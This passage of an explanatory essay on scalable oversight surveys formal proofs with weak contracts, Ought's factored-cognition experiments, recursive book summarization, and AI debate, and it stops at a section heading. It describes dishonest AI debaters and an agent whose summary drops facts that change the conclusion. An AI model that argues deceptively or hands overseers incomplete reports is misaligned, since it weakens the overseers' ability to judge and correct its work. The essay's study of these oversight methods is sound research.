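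Lean does protect against some mistakes in a definition. If the list of groups omitted one that belonged there, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But an extra entry could go unnoticed, at least with a statement like the one in van Doorn (2019), *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, which requires every finite simple group to be on the list but doesn't require every group on the list to be simple. In general, an error that makes the theorem too strong is likely to stop the proof, while an error that makes it too weak can go unnoticed.

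Van Doorn's work also shows why a reader should look at the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. He wanted to write down the theorem and its definitions before anyone had formalized the proof, so he added an axiom that let him omit the proof of any statement. This was sensible for his purpose, and he declared it openly. But anyone who used the same axiom in a supposedly finished proof could prove anything. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used inside its lemmas, so a reader can check them without reading the lemmas.

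### No crashes, within stated limits

Software has to run on a physical machine alongside other programs, so its contracts also need limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude had to prove that the test programs would not crash on any input below a set size.

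The work produced about 180 million lines of proof in Rocq, another proof assistant, and exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading structured text. The proofs cover the compiled code that a processor runs, so they would also catch a memory error that the compiler introduced.

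EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the main limits of the proofs. They apply to 239 specified entry points, to inputs smaller than 64 MB, and to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

That is a strong guarantee, but an overseer can't rely on it alone to judge a larger product that uses the library. The product may call a function that the fuzz test never reached, or run on a different kind of processor with different compiled code. It may also use the library from several threads at once, whereas Anthropic's test programs were single-threaded. HBase broke because it relied on just this kind of unwritten assumption about threads. A library that always returns the wrong answer without crashing would also satisfy the contract.

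In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services and so has an interest in saying this, but the limits of the library proofs support their point.

### Verified programs with almost nothing to prove

People also have AI write contracts, and a contract can be so weak that it is easy to satisfy. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified code in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against its contract. With ten attempts at each of 164 simple programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But in 94.7% of the accepted programs, the contract guaranteed nothing about the result.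 Only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a separately defined specification.

Most of the programs probably worked, since 93% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. The verifier checked other things, such as whether the programs would finish, but Claude seldom wrote a guarantee about the result because the prompt's example didn't include one. The 1.9% also understates how many contracts were useful, because a programmer can write a good guarantee without referring to a separate specification.

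Vempaty and colleagues give an example of a contract that is too weak. A program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, even when the list is 5, 3, 7 and the correct answer is 7.

Their own system uses seven agents to split each problem into components, write the specifications and prove that the code meets them. It rejects any component whose guarantee does not refer to a specification. Programs whose components had all passed still failed hidden tests as a whole in 124 of 1,080 cases on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 on another. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in translating the code or running the tests, and faults in how the verified components fit together. The totals do not show how many failures each caused.

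A more direct check is to give the contract some wrong answers and see whether it rejects them. On the second benchmark, Vempaty and colleagues ran a set of checks, including this one, on 1,316 programs that had passed both verification and the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) passed the whole set. An overseer who hears that every component is verified should therefore ask to see the contracts and test them with a few wrong answers.

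## Ought's experiments: judging an argument one step at a time

A lemma can stand in for its own proof because its statement contains everything the rest of the larger proof is allowed to use. Most arguments an overseer has to judge are in ordinary language, with no such statements and no program to check the steps. The research lab Ought tested whether people could still split this kind of work into parts. In 2018 it had programmers pass puzzles along a chain, and in 2020 it had judges assess arguments about film reviews, with each judge seeing only one step.

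### A person who can consult copies of themselves

Both experiments were about factored cognition, the idea that people or machines can answer a hard question by dividing it into self-contained subquestions, dividing those again, and combining the answers. A subquestion is self-contained if someone can answer it without knowing the larger question. Ordinary teamwork is less strict than this, since the engineers who designed the PW4098's turbine blades, for example, knew they were working on an engine.

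Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described an extreme version in 2016. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose Hugh wants to know whether a 300-page contract exposes his company to a lawsuit, and nobody in the tree has time to read more than a page or so. Hugh gives half the contract to one copy of himself and half to another, and each splits its half the same way. After eight rounds of halving, each copy has just over a page. If a definition on page 3 changes the meaning of a clause on page 240, the copy reading page 240 won't know, and Hugh will find out only if someone thinks to ask about it.

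Nobody can build Hugh's machine, but developers could try to approximate it. Pace's *Humans Consulting HCH* places the idea within discussions of iterated amplification, a training method with two alternating steps. In the amplification step, a person answers harder questions with help from several copies of a model that can imitate people on small tasks. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to give the team's answers by itself. The new model then replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. If every question leads to two subquestions, ten rounds approximate a tree with 1,024 people in its bottom row.

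The hope is that the system starts out trustworthy, stays that way because each step is small, and becomes far more capable than any one person. The experiments were mainly relevant to capability. If people who each see so little of the task can't do the work, it matters less whether a system built from them would stay trustworthy.

### Forty puzzles and a bug that nobody found

The first experiment, Relay, ran from September to November 2018. Players worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematical insight and a working program. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to work on the problem, using a shared document for notes and a code editor. The next player took over the notes and code for another ten minutes, and so on until someone got the right answer, which the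 website could confirm.

In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They began 40 problems and solved four.

Most problems got little time, so this result is not a clear failure. An earlier count by Ought, when 98 people had signed up, lists 281 attempts, or about seven turns (70 minutes) per problem. The organizers had expected one person working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes, so even a fairly efficient relay would have left many problems unfinished. One problem still counted as unsolved after 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001.

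The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. Their program had to keep track of which digits a number contained, but one line recorded the first digit wrongly, and the error was still there when the last player finished. Every player who inherited the line could have read it. But each had only ten minutes, and had to understand the problem, the notes and the code before having any reason to suspect that line. Each player passed on the program without good evidence of which parts were correct.

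One player later recalled opening ten-page documents and using the whole turn to read them. This player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Ought noted similar tactics, including writing tests for subproblems and using part of a turn to prepare the next one.

The organizers drew no firm conclusion about factored cognition. They had not rigorously compared the results with those of people working alone, most players had little practice, and some could not have solved the problems even if nobody had divided the work. A failure could therefore have come from the division of work, the choice of problems, the players or the software. Relay also didn't require players to divide problems into subquestions, so it only loosely tested the kind of tree that HCH uses.

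Ought separately tested trees using software called Mosaic. The organizers ran seven one-hour sessions with groups of seven to ten people. In six sessions, the groups answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. People usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The organizers thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

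### Film reviews in one-step pieces

In the 2020 experiment, participants checked an argument instead of solving a problem. For each trial, an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, meaning the expert was at least 90% sure either way. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then made the best case for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert who had also read the review chose quotations to rebut it.

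Ought called each argument a claim tree and prepared it at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the main claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations. Each judge saw either one subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims. Those who saw the main claim had to assume that the subclaims were true and say how likely that made the main claim.

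The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Judges made 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them about the 207 steps at depth 2. A tree passed only if every step passed.

At least four people judged each step, and the researchers combined their answers by choosing a percentile of the judgments and a threshold it had to exceed. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for instance, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails at any threshold above that. Because the researchers wanted above all to avoid accepting false claims, they looked for the settings at each depth that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, above 80%.

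| Depth | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The first two rows include two extra trees. Because about half the claims were false, a judge who rejected every claim would have had an accuracy of 0.51. At depth 2, the judges got 34 trees right, nine more than they would have by rejecting every claim. They rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also more than half of the true ones.

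The researchers chose these settings after seeing the results, so the figures are probably better than a fresh test would produce. Other settings at depth 2 gave quite different results. The counts below are calculated from the rates Ought published.

| Judgment used for each step | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.67 |
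| 25th percentile | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.55 |

Using the 1st percentile nearly gives the most sceptical judge a veto. This worked better than the median because judges tended to believe what they read. On most steps their average was above 50%, even when the expert knew the claim was false. They also disagreed widely about the same step, so a veto can easily reject a good argument. If each step of a sound four-step argument has a 90% chance of passing, the whole argument passes only 66% of the time.

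The experiment shows that people who each see one step can sometimes tell a good argument from a bad one. The difference between depth 1 and depth 2 was too small for the researchers to be sure which was better, which matters for HCH because its trees would be far deeper.

### When a quotation misleads on its own

One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Read alone, these phrases suggest teenagers, but Ebert meant immature adults. Other remarks in the review make this clear, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate.

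Ought describes the general pattern with two probabilities. If S is the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who reasons well from the quotation alone should think the claim more likely true than false, even though a reader of the whole review should be confident that it is false.

The second expert could try to correct the impression with another quotation, but had only about 200 characters, while a whole review might run to 5,000. To move a judge from 60% (odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the claim) to 10% (odds of 1 to 9), the rest of the review has to shift the odds by a factor of 13.5. If five separate remarks contribute equally and independently to that shift, each changes the odds by a factor of about 1.7, so a rebuttal with room for one remark brings the judge down only to 47%.

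Both experts had read the whole review, so the information was lost when they reported what they had read. The format let them pass on only short quotations, and the evidence against the claim did not fit into one. Extra judges would not have helped, because they would have seen the same quotation.

The same limit made some true claims hard to support. One review describes a woman who meets an old racist at work, gets stuck behind a smoking pickup truck and has a stranger in a bar spoil the plot of her book. A reader can't tell much about how good the film is from any single sentence, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable.

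### Evidence that was never there

To study the mistakes, the researchers used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. They examined nine false claims that had passed (the published rates imply eight). In eight of the nine, judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing.

One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Four subclaims supported it:

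- The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that it is spreading despite the ban.

All four subclaims can be true while the claim is false. Ebert was pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history, and the subclaims don't include any statement that the politics was what pleased him. The judge of the main claim had all four subclaims and could in principle have noticed the gap, but only by working out what evidence the claim needed and checking whether it was there. That is harder than spotting a bad sentence, particularly when three of the subclaims are about politics and make the claim feel familiar.

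The second expert could not point out the gap either, because rebuttals had to be quotations and the expert could not quote something the review didn't mention. Ought proposed letting the expert write rebuttals in their own words but had not tested this. In debate, a related method of AI oversight, judges usually see the whole exchange before they decide.

Language models have also had trouble noticing missing material. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model scored 71 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed lines and false alarms. On changes to computer code, no model scored above 40. When the researchers added lines to a poem instead, the three models they tested found them almost perfectly. All 14 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier,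 and later ones may do better.

This task was easier than the one Ought's judges faced, because the models had the complete original for comparison. Scores rose by about 36% on average when Fu and colleagues marked each gap with a placeholder, which suggests a remedy that could also help human judges. A form for judging arguments could list the evidence each claim needs and leave a blank wherever nobody has supplied it.

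### Wentworth's case against dividing up thought

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at breaking mental work into parts, and that proposals such as HCH would therefore fail. He presented this as a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions, harsher than his considered view.

He started from the premise that HCH and its relatives are made of people, or of models that imitate people, so they should share the weaknesses of human organizations. Wei Dai objected in the comments that, unlike HCH, real institutions have members with conflicting interests and expensive labour. Economists mostly explain the inefficiency of markets and firms by conflicting interests, so much of that inefficiency might disappear in a tree of identical copies with the same goals. If coordination is scarce, the tree could also add coordinators cheaply.

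Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought the harder problem was information, such as working out whose contribution had led to a result. Another commenter supported him with the example of housemates during the pandemic who trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They saved much of that time by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. From the price, they could judge how much a risk would affect the others, which they had not known despite meaning well. Wei Dai accepted that finding this out takes work, but doubted that the work would matter as much when labour is nearly free.

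The two lost Mars probes and the PW4098 support Wentworth on this point. Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators and thruster team had no conflict of interest, since both wanted the probe to arrive, but they used different units. Cheap labour would help only if some of it was used to look for such mismatches.

Wentworth next argued that businesses have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries and haven't. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect an owner who is also a lawyer to write a much better contract than the two working together. A commenter who had worked on engineering teams similarly said that the best fix for a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm. In the commenter's experience, ten people could design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explained things to each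 other and came to share much of the same understanding.

Another commenter replied that large companies plainly achieve things that individuals can't, often by giving people different parts of the work. Wentworth agreed that some problems divide well and gave assembly lines as an example. But he claimed that a plan to align AI by factoring every problem could fail if there were even one subproblem that people cannot divide without missing something crucial. This is the strongest part of his argument, because listing successful divisions doesn't refute it. It is a weaker objection to a more modest plan that factors some tasks and has one person or team examine the rest whole.

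Another reply was that developers can work out a detailed procedure once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas a human organization has to train each member. Wentworth agreed that this was a real difference, but thought that if so much depended on it, researchers should already be testing such procedures on people. The same commenter pointed out that a tree could become vastly larger than any bureaucracy. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He feared that in a very large tree, a catchy but mistaken message could survive because people at each level found it persuasive enough to pass upward.

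Wentworth also cited Relay as evidence, but his account differs from the published one. He thought turns lasted about five minutes, though he was unsure, while the organizers report ten. A participant had told him that progress was mostly not cumulative, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. The organizers don't mention this, and they describe one problem, Prize Strings, on which players quickly built on earlier work and reached the right answer. Both accounts could be true if they describe different problems. But Wentworth concluded that the players had "utterly failed" to factor the problems, while the organizers thought the experiment could not settle much.

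His argument is mainly about solving problems. For checking, an overseer may be able to rely on someone who has already seen the whole to divide it up, as Ought did with the film reviews. But the division still caused problems. The analysis of mistakes included 12 true claims that judges had rejected, and eight of them involved substantial errors by the experts who had built the trees.

### What language models do with separate steps

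In an early test, EleutherAI asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to work out sums such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. The model got 66% of the simplest problems right when it wrote out each step, compared with 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, it got 17% right with steps and 2% without. Dividing the work into steps helped at every level, but accuracy fell quickly as nesting increased because one wrong step made the final answer wrong.

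Voting can stop such errors from building up. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, produced one move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It completed the puzzle without an error.

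If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, about one step in a billion goes wrong, so a million-move solution has roughly a 99.9% chance of being perfect. Without voting, the chance is practically zero. A similar check after each turn might have caught the bug that remained after 41 players had taken their turns.

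But the puzzle is unusually easy to divide. The next move depends only on the position of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they put everything needed for the next move in every prompt. Ought's judges often lacked what they needed, and in that case voting can make the verdict less reliable. If only 40% of judges would reject the claim about high-school activists after seeing the quotation, the same rule would reject it 23% of the time.

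Limiting what each step can see can also make a model harder to mislead. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a model related to Claude 1.3 answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. It got 86.0% right when it reasoned through each question in one go, and 81.8% when separate calls answered the subquestions without seeing the original question. But when the researchers added misleading cues to the prompt, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with ordinary reasoning and by only 3.6 with separate calls. Isolating the subquestions removed some helpful context but also most of the effect of the misleading cues, a tradeoff that an overseer worried about persuasive but dishonest arguments might accept.

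More recent work has also found errors that checking each part separately would miss. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested questions that need two facts, and found that models sometimes answered both subquestions correctly but got the full question wrong, in up to 18% of cases. A text can also mislead even if a reviewer confirms every statement in it. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduced a benchmark of such texts, made from summaries of books and television episodes. Suppose a summary truthfully reports that Anna left the house and that the house burned down, but puts the fire second when it came first. A reviewer who checks the two statements separately will pass both, although the order now suggests that Anna may have started the fire.

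*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting claims into smaller ones mixed, because splitting improves accuracy but adds noise. It found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees a split will preserve a claim's truth. It also warns that even a split that preserves truth may lose what the original wording implied.

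## Summarising whole books from summaries of their parts

In Ought's film-review experiment, the experts who divided up each argument had read the whole review. OpenAI tried a harder case, in which people trained a model to summarise books without having to read them. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise the summaries, until a single summary covered the whole book. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents this as a test of scalable oversight. The method is a form of iterated amplification in which a fixed program divides the task.

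### Training on books that nobody had to read

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise again, and usually repeated this step twice more. The final summary could have at most 384 tokens, about a three-hundredth of the book's length.

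People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and a second model learned to predict which one they would prefer. The summariser was trained to write summaries that the second model predicted people would prefer. It started with passages from the beginning of a book and moved on to summarising its own summaries as the early ones improved.

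A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. To save that time, people judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the bottom level, that text consisted of other summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that it was for marriage. A person checking the summary at the next level up would see "marriage" in the model's input and have no reason to object.

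Wu and colleagues would have liked people to consult the original book when the summaries were confusing. They started with a simpler version that left this out, because their models could not take in enough text and because consulting the book would have made the work harder.

### What readers of the whole book thought

For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 just over 5% of the time and a 5 just over 15% of the time. OpenAI describes a 6 as similar to the average human summary. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

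The ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any of the separate summarising tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that built up from one level to the next. An overseer who averaged the ratings of the separate tasks would have overrated the finished summaries.

Readers complained that the model confused characters and often listed events with no sense of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned the presidency. Readers gave a 3 to a summary of Yaa Gyasi's novel *Transcendent Kingdom* that seems to turn the narrator's brother into two people. A brother called Buzz dies of a heroin overdose in the first paragraph, and a basketball player called Nana dies of one in the second.

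The researchers thought more training at the top level could in theory make the summaries more coherent, but they found such training difficult. A model trained on every level of the tree did no better than one trained only on the tree's first branch. The researchers could not explain this, though they noticed people agreed less about which summary was better when the source summaries were incoherent.

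They also suspected a problem that more training might not fix. A novel can show love or resentment growing through many small signs, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. In a mystery, a detail's importance may become clear only much later.

### The cook's confession

Suppose that in chapter 2 of a detective novel, a maid reads a recipe aloud to the cook, who never learned to read or write. The rest of the chapter is about a quarrel over an inheritance. In chapter 30, the police find a handwritten confession in the cook's name and close the case. A reader who remembers that the cook can't write knows that somebody forged the confession and that the murderer has escaped.

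The reviewer of chapter 2 approves a summary of the quarrel, and the reviewer of chapter 30 approves "The police find the cook's written confession." The combined summary says that the cook did it. If the author changed chapter 2 so that the cook read the recipe herself, the confession might be genuine, but both chapter summaries could stay the same. The two versions of the novel need different overall summaries but produce identical chapter summaries, so the split fails the preservation test.

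Reading chapter 2 more carefully would not solve this, because the same chapter could belong to many different novels. In another one, the solution might depend on a slow kitchen clock or on which guest refused the fish. The reviewer can't tell which detail to keep, because the chapter's words are the same in every case. If the chapter has 200 details, all equally likely to matter, and the summary has room for five, it will include the right one 2.5% of the time. OpenAI's guidelines lowered that chance further by telling people to penalise summaries that included small details unnecessarily.

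If the reviewer kept all 200 details, the reviewers of the other chapters would have to do the same, and whoever judged the whole would have to read something as long as the book.

Some clues look strange enough to attract attention. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (2026) gives the example of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, in which one of Sir Henry's boots disappears from a hotel. The reader learns much later that the thief took it to train the hound to follow Sir Henry's scent. A reviewer told to keep anything unexplained would keep the boot, but probably not the recipe, which doesn't seem to need explaining.

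### Passing earlier context down

Along with each new passage, OpenAI's model received as many summaries of earlier parts of the book as would fit in its input. These summaries can remind the reviewer for chapter 30 who the cook is, but they can't restore a fact that the summary of chapter 2 left out.

Another way to pass context along is to read the book in order and keep updating one summary, compressing it whenever it gets too long. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with merging separate summaries, on 100 recently published books. Its score is the percentage of a summary's sentences that are free of problems such as unexplained characters or missing motives. With GPT-4, merging scored 89.1 and updating scored 82.5. The four human judges preferred the updated summaries for detail, by 83% to 11%, but slightly preferred the merged ones overall, by 54% to 44%.

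Updating worked better when the model did it less often. Claude 2's score rose from 78.6 with passages of 2,048 tokens to 90.9 with passages of 88,000, about the same as its score for merging. But the summaries made from longer passages tended to omit the beginning or middle of a book. The summary of one novel about several generations of a family left out the first generation.

These scores measure how well a summary reads, and neither the human annotators nor the automatic scorer checked it against the book. A summary that wrongly blamed the cook could get full marks. Updating is also likely to lose the recipe, since the model could cut it at any point in the 27 chapters before it matters.

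A system can also give the original passages to the model that merges the summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) found that this made summaries more factual. Passages worked best as support for the summaries, because on their own they drew attention to peripheral details. In the cook example, the system would still have to recognise that a recipe in chapter 2 is relevant to a confession in chapter 30.

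### Sending questions back

Wu and colleagues also tried adding a question to every step, which the model had to answer from the text in front of it, or else summarise whatever was relevant. In a small test, the researchers judged that the results correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Given the question "Can the cook write?", the model can look for relevant details in chapter 2. But the model had to process the whole book again for every question, and someone who reads a summary containing a neat confession might never think to ask whether the cook can write.

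Later systems keep the original text available, which makes it easier to ask questions late. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the text is stored outside the model, which writes programs to search it and to send pieces of it, with questions, to other model calls. The usual alternative is compaction, in which a model summarises earlier material whenever it runs out of room. Compaction assumes that "some details that appear early in the prompt can safely be forgotten".

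The researchers tested both with GPT-5. One task needed facts from a few of 1,000 documents, another needed nearly every entry in a long list, and the third was to find all pairs of entries that met some condition. Scores are out of 100.

| Method | Documents | Whole list | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything at once | 0 (too long) | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Keep the original, no questions to other calls | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
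| Keep the original, one level of questions | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| Keep the original, up to three levels | 92 | 58 | 76 |

For the documents, most of the gain over compaction came from keeping the original text. Sending questions to other calls helped more with the list and the pairs. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it used a stronger model for its questions than the compaction system used for its summaries. Adding levels did not always help. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, the score on the whole list fell from 48 with one level to 32 with three, and the researchers blame programming mistakes that spread to the lower calls.

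*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same approach and says that keeping each call short prevents any loss of accuracy on long inputs. But Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy still falls as the input grows, though more slowly.

### Reading everything at once

A novel no longer has to be split to fit into a model. According to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from 2026, accepts up to a million tokens, which is far longer than most novels. A model given the whole book has both the recipe and the confession, but it may still fail to connect them. GPT-5 scored almost nothing on the pairs task when it read the text directly, even though the task was only about 32,000 tokens long and GPT-5's window is 272,000.

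Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise 25 classics, either from the full text or from memory. Summaries from the full text were more complete on average. But for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has nearly half a million words, summaries from memory did much better in some of the comparisons. The researchers suspect that the models missed material in the middle of the text. A model's memory of a famous novel probably includes summaries by people who read it, and an overseer of new work has no such summaries to use.

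Whether to split a text therefore depends on which causes more errors, the length or the split. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, express the share of the ideal score that a split system keeps as a product:

share kept = share kept by the best possible reports × share kept in merging × share kept despite workers' mistakes.

If the three shares are 60%, 90% and 80%, the system keeps their product, about 43%. Perfect workers and perfect merging would raise that only to 60%, because the reports leave out the other 40%. The researchers call this the "silo effect".

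They tested six tasks on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, using GPT-4o and other models from 2024. Splitting the text matched or beat the best single reading on every task except naming a hidden speaker in a long script, where the clues were spread across too many parts. Splitting worked well for finding the second-smallest number in a list, once a planning model told each worker to return the two smallest numbers in its part. The planner could do this because it knew the question in advance. Splitting also did well at summarising, but the researchers measured that by overlap with the wording of a reference summary, a score that would hardly change if one clue were missing.

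More recent tests have not settled which method is best for clues like the recipe. Fu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Context*, gave a small model 234 multiple-choice questions about 30 detective novels. The model got 126 right with a map of the people and events, 120 with a compressed version of the book, and 94 with no book at all. The map's six-question lead is too small to mean much, especially as it was the best of five versions. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in summaries of novels, which requires them to compare chapters, not just check each passage separately.

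Larger context windows have made OpenAI's method unnecessary for most novels, and the newest models may handle long texts better than the ones tested. But Zhang and colleagues expect AI agents to work through tens or hundreds of millions of tokens on long tasks, which is still too much for a model to read at once. A person overseeing such an agent will have to rely on summaries for much shorter texts than the agent does.

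### Facts that disappear between levels of an office task

An agent can lose facts this way even when it does the whole job itself, because it works on one subtask at a time and carries forward only some of what it finds. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent reviewing a company's software subscriptions to recommend which to cancel. While collecting usage figures, the agent notices that most of the activity on one tool comes from service accounts, which programs use to log in. It then passes only the human logins to the next step, so a heavily used tool looks dormant.

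Suppose five people log in to each of two tools, but programs also use the first one 40,000 times a month. Both appear in the comparison as "5 logins", so a manager who sees only the comparison might cancel both. Unlike the reviewer of chapter 2, the agent had enough information to avoid this. It had seen the service accounts and knew that the figures would help decide which tools to cancel.

Ritchie and colleagues' subscription example is hypothetical, but they saw a similar mistake in a real test. A model had to calculate yearly growth from a workbook in which formulas produced some of the figures. It read the formulas as text and discarded them as non-numeric, although the report needed their results. After further training on 363 office tasks, the model reopened the workbook and retrieved the calculated values.

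Training also raised the number of tasks the model completed from four to eleven in a separate set of 40. The researchers looked for such mistakes only in tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model had completed, so their examples don't show how often agents lose facts between levels.

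## Debates over long arguments: a flaw that no single step reveals

When an AI agent's summary leaves out something important, a second agent that has seen the same material could point it out. In the novel with the forged confession, for example, it could cite the scene in chapter 2 that shows the cook can't write. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to correct each other in this way.

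In the debate game that Irving and colleagues propose, two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and each system tries only to win. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one system says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that a passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Irving and colleagues argue that if both systems play well enough, this single line of argument is evidence about all the lines they could have followed, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

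### Settling a large question with one small check

Their clearest example is counting prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater gives the wrong number of primes below 1,024. The rules require it to say how many are below 512, which fixes the number in the upper half. Since the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the honest debater says which. The debaters then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one primality test instead of 1,024.

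This works because a false total always contains a false part, and the honest debater can always find it. Irving and colleagues generalized this by proving that, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. For debates in ordinary language, they relied on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" and said that only experiments could show where it holds.

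Each judge in Ought's film-review experiment also saw one step, but between them the judges covered every step. In a debate that keeps splitting the disputed claim, the judge may see only one step, so the outcome depends on the honest debater steering the debate towards the right one.

### When neither side can find the false step

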